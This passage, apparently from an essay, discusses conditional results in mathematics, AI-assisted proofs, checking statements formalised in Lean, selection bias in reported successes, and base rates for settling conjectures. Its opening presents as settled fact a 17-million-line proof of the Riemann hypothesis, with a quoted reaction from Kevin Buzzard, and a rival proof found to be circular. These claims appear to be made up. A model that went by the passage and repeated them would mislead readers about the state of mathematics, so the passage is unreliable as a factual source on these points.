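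The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. When its 17-million-line proof appeared, nobody had read it through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists the shorter versions and explanations that people working with AI produced within days. Theorems that assume the hypothesis became unconditional without any of these, but anyone who hoped to reuse the proof's methods had to wait until someone could explain them.

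AI can also expose an unstated assumption in a claimed proof. McBurnett describes a rival 940-page proof, written without AI, that about ninety people and their coding agents translated into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so its author had presented a circular conditional result as a proof.

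The formal statement may also differ from the intended one. If it omits a condition, a prover may "construct" a trivial object that nobody wanted, or use a special case to refute the statement even though the intended claim is true. Jenne and colleagues found counterexamples, including the group with a single element, that probably worked only because of such omissions. Some came with a note that they refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggestions for repairing it. Adamczewski thinks at least some of the 492 Lean statements are probably wrong and wrong ones are likely to be easier to settle, so the success rate may be a little too high.

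One safeguard is writing the statement in several ways. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of statements in Lean, encourages contributors to add alternative versions of the same informal claim. The collection also includes small test statements. For an existence assumption, a good test is to prove that trivial objects don't satisfy the requirements and that a few familiar examples meet the ones they should.

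Tao's lecture is itself a conditional argument. He asks the audience to suppose that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and works out what mathematicians should then do. He also argues that examining the goals of mathematics would be valuable even if the supposition were false, which corresponds to a large S in the calculation.

### How often do conjectures turn out true?

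Famous successes are a poor guide to p. The Monster is well known in the field, but few people write up a conditional programme that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 10 of 100 programmes succeed, and that people still talk about 9 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Someone who has heard only of those 19 will think that nearly half of all programmes succeed. Tao gives the same warning about AI in mathematics, where people announce successes and rarely mention failures or the number of attempts.

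Jenne and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing their 200 conjectures at random. Besides the 70 counterexamples, the models proposed 55 proofs, and 84 per cent of these answers passed the AI review. No human expert checked them. If all the answers were right, between 28 and 65 per cent of the conjectures would be true, depending on how many of the 75 unsettled ones are true. The actual share may be in the upper part of that range, because false conjectures seem easier to settle. Counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 49 to 33 in the first round, but proofs led by 11 to 6 in the third. Some of the conjectures with counterexamples may also be true in the form their authors intended.

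AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long conjectures take to settle, using those mentioned on Wikipedia, with results up to 2020. It finds a half-life of about 117 years, at which rate an open conjecture would have about a 6 per cent chance of being settled in the next ten years. But Wikipedia probably leaves out many conjectures that were settled quickly and forgotten, and the data predate today's AI provers. Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied similar data in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* and concluded that there was too little for a meaningful answer, partly because the number of mathematicians has grown so much.

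None of these studies is specifically about existence assumptions, so estimates of p will often be little better than guesses. This is another reason to prefer results with a large S. In the invented example, with everything else fixed, result A is worth between 30 and 40 points whatever the probability of its assumption, while result B could be worth anything from −10 to 40.
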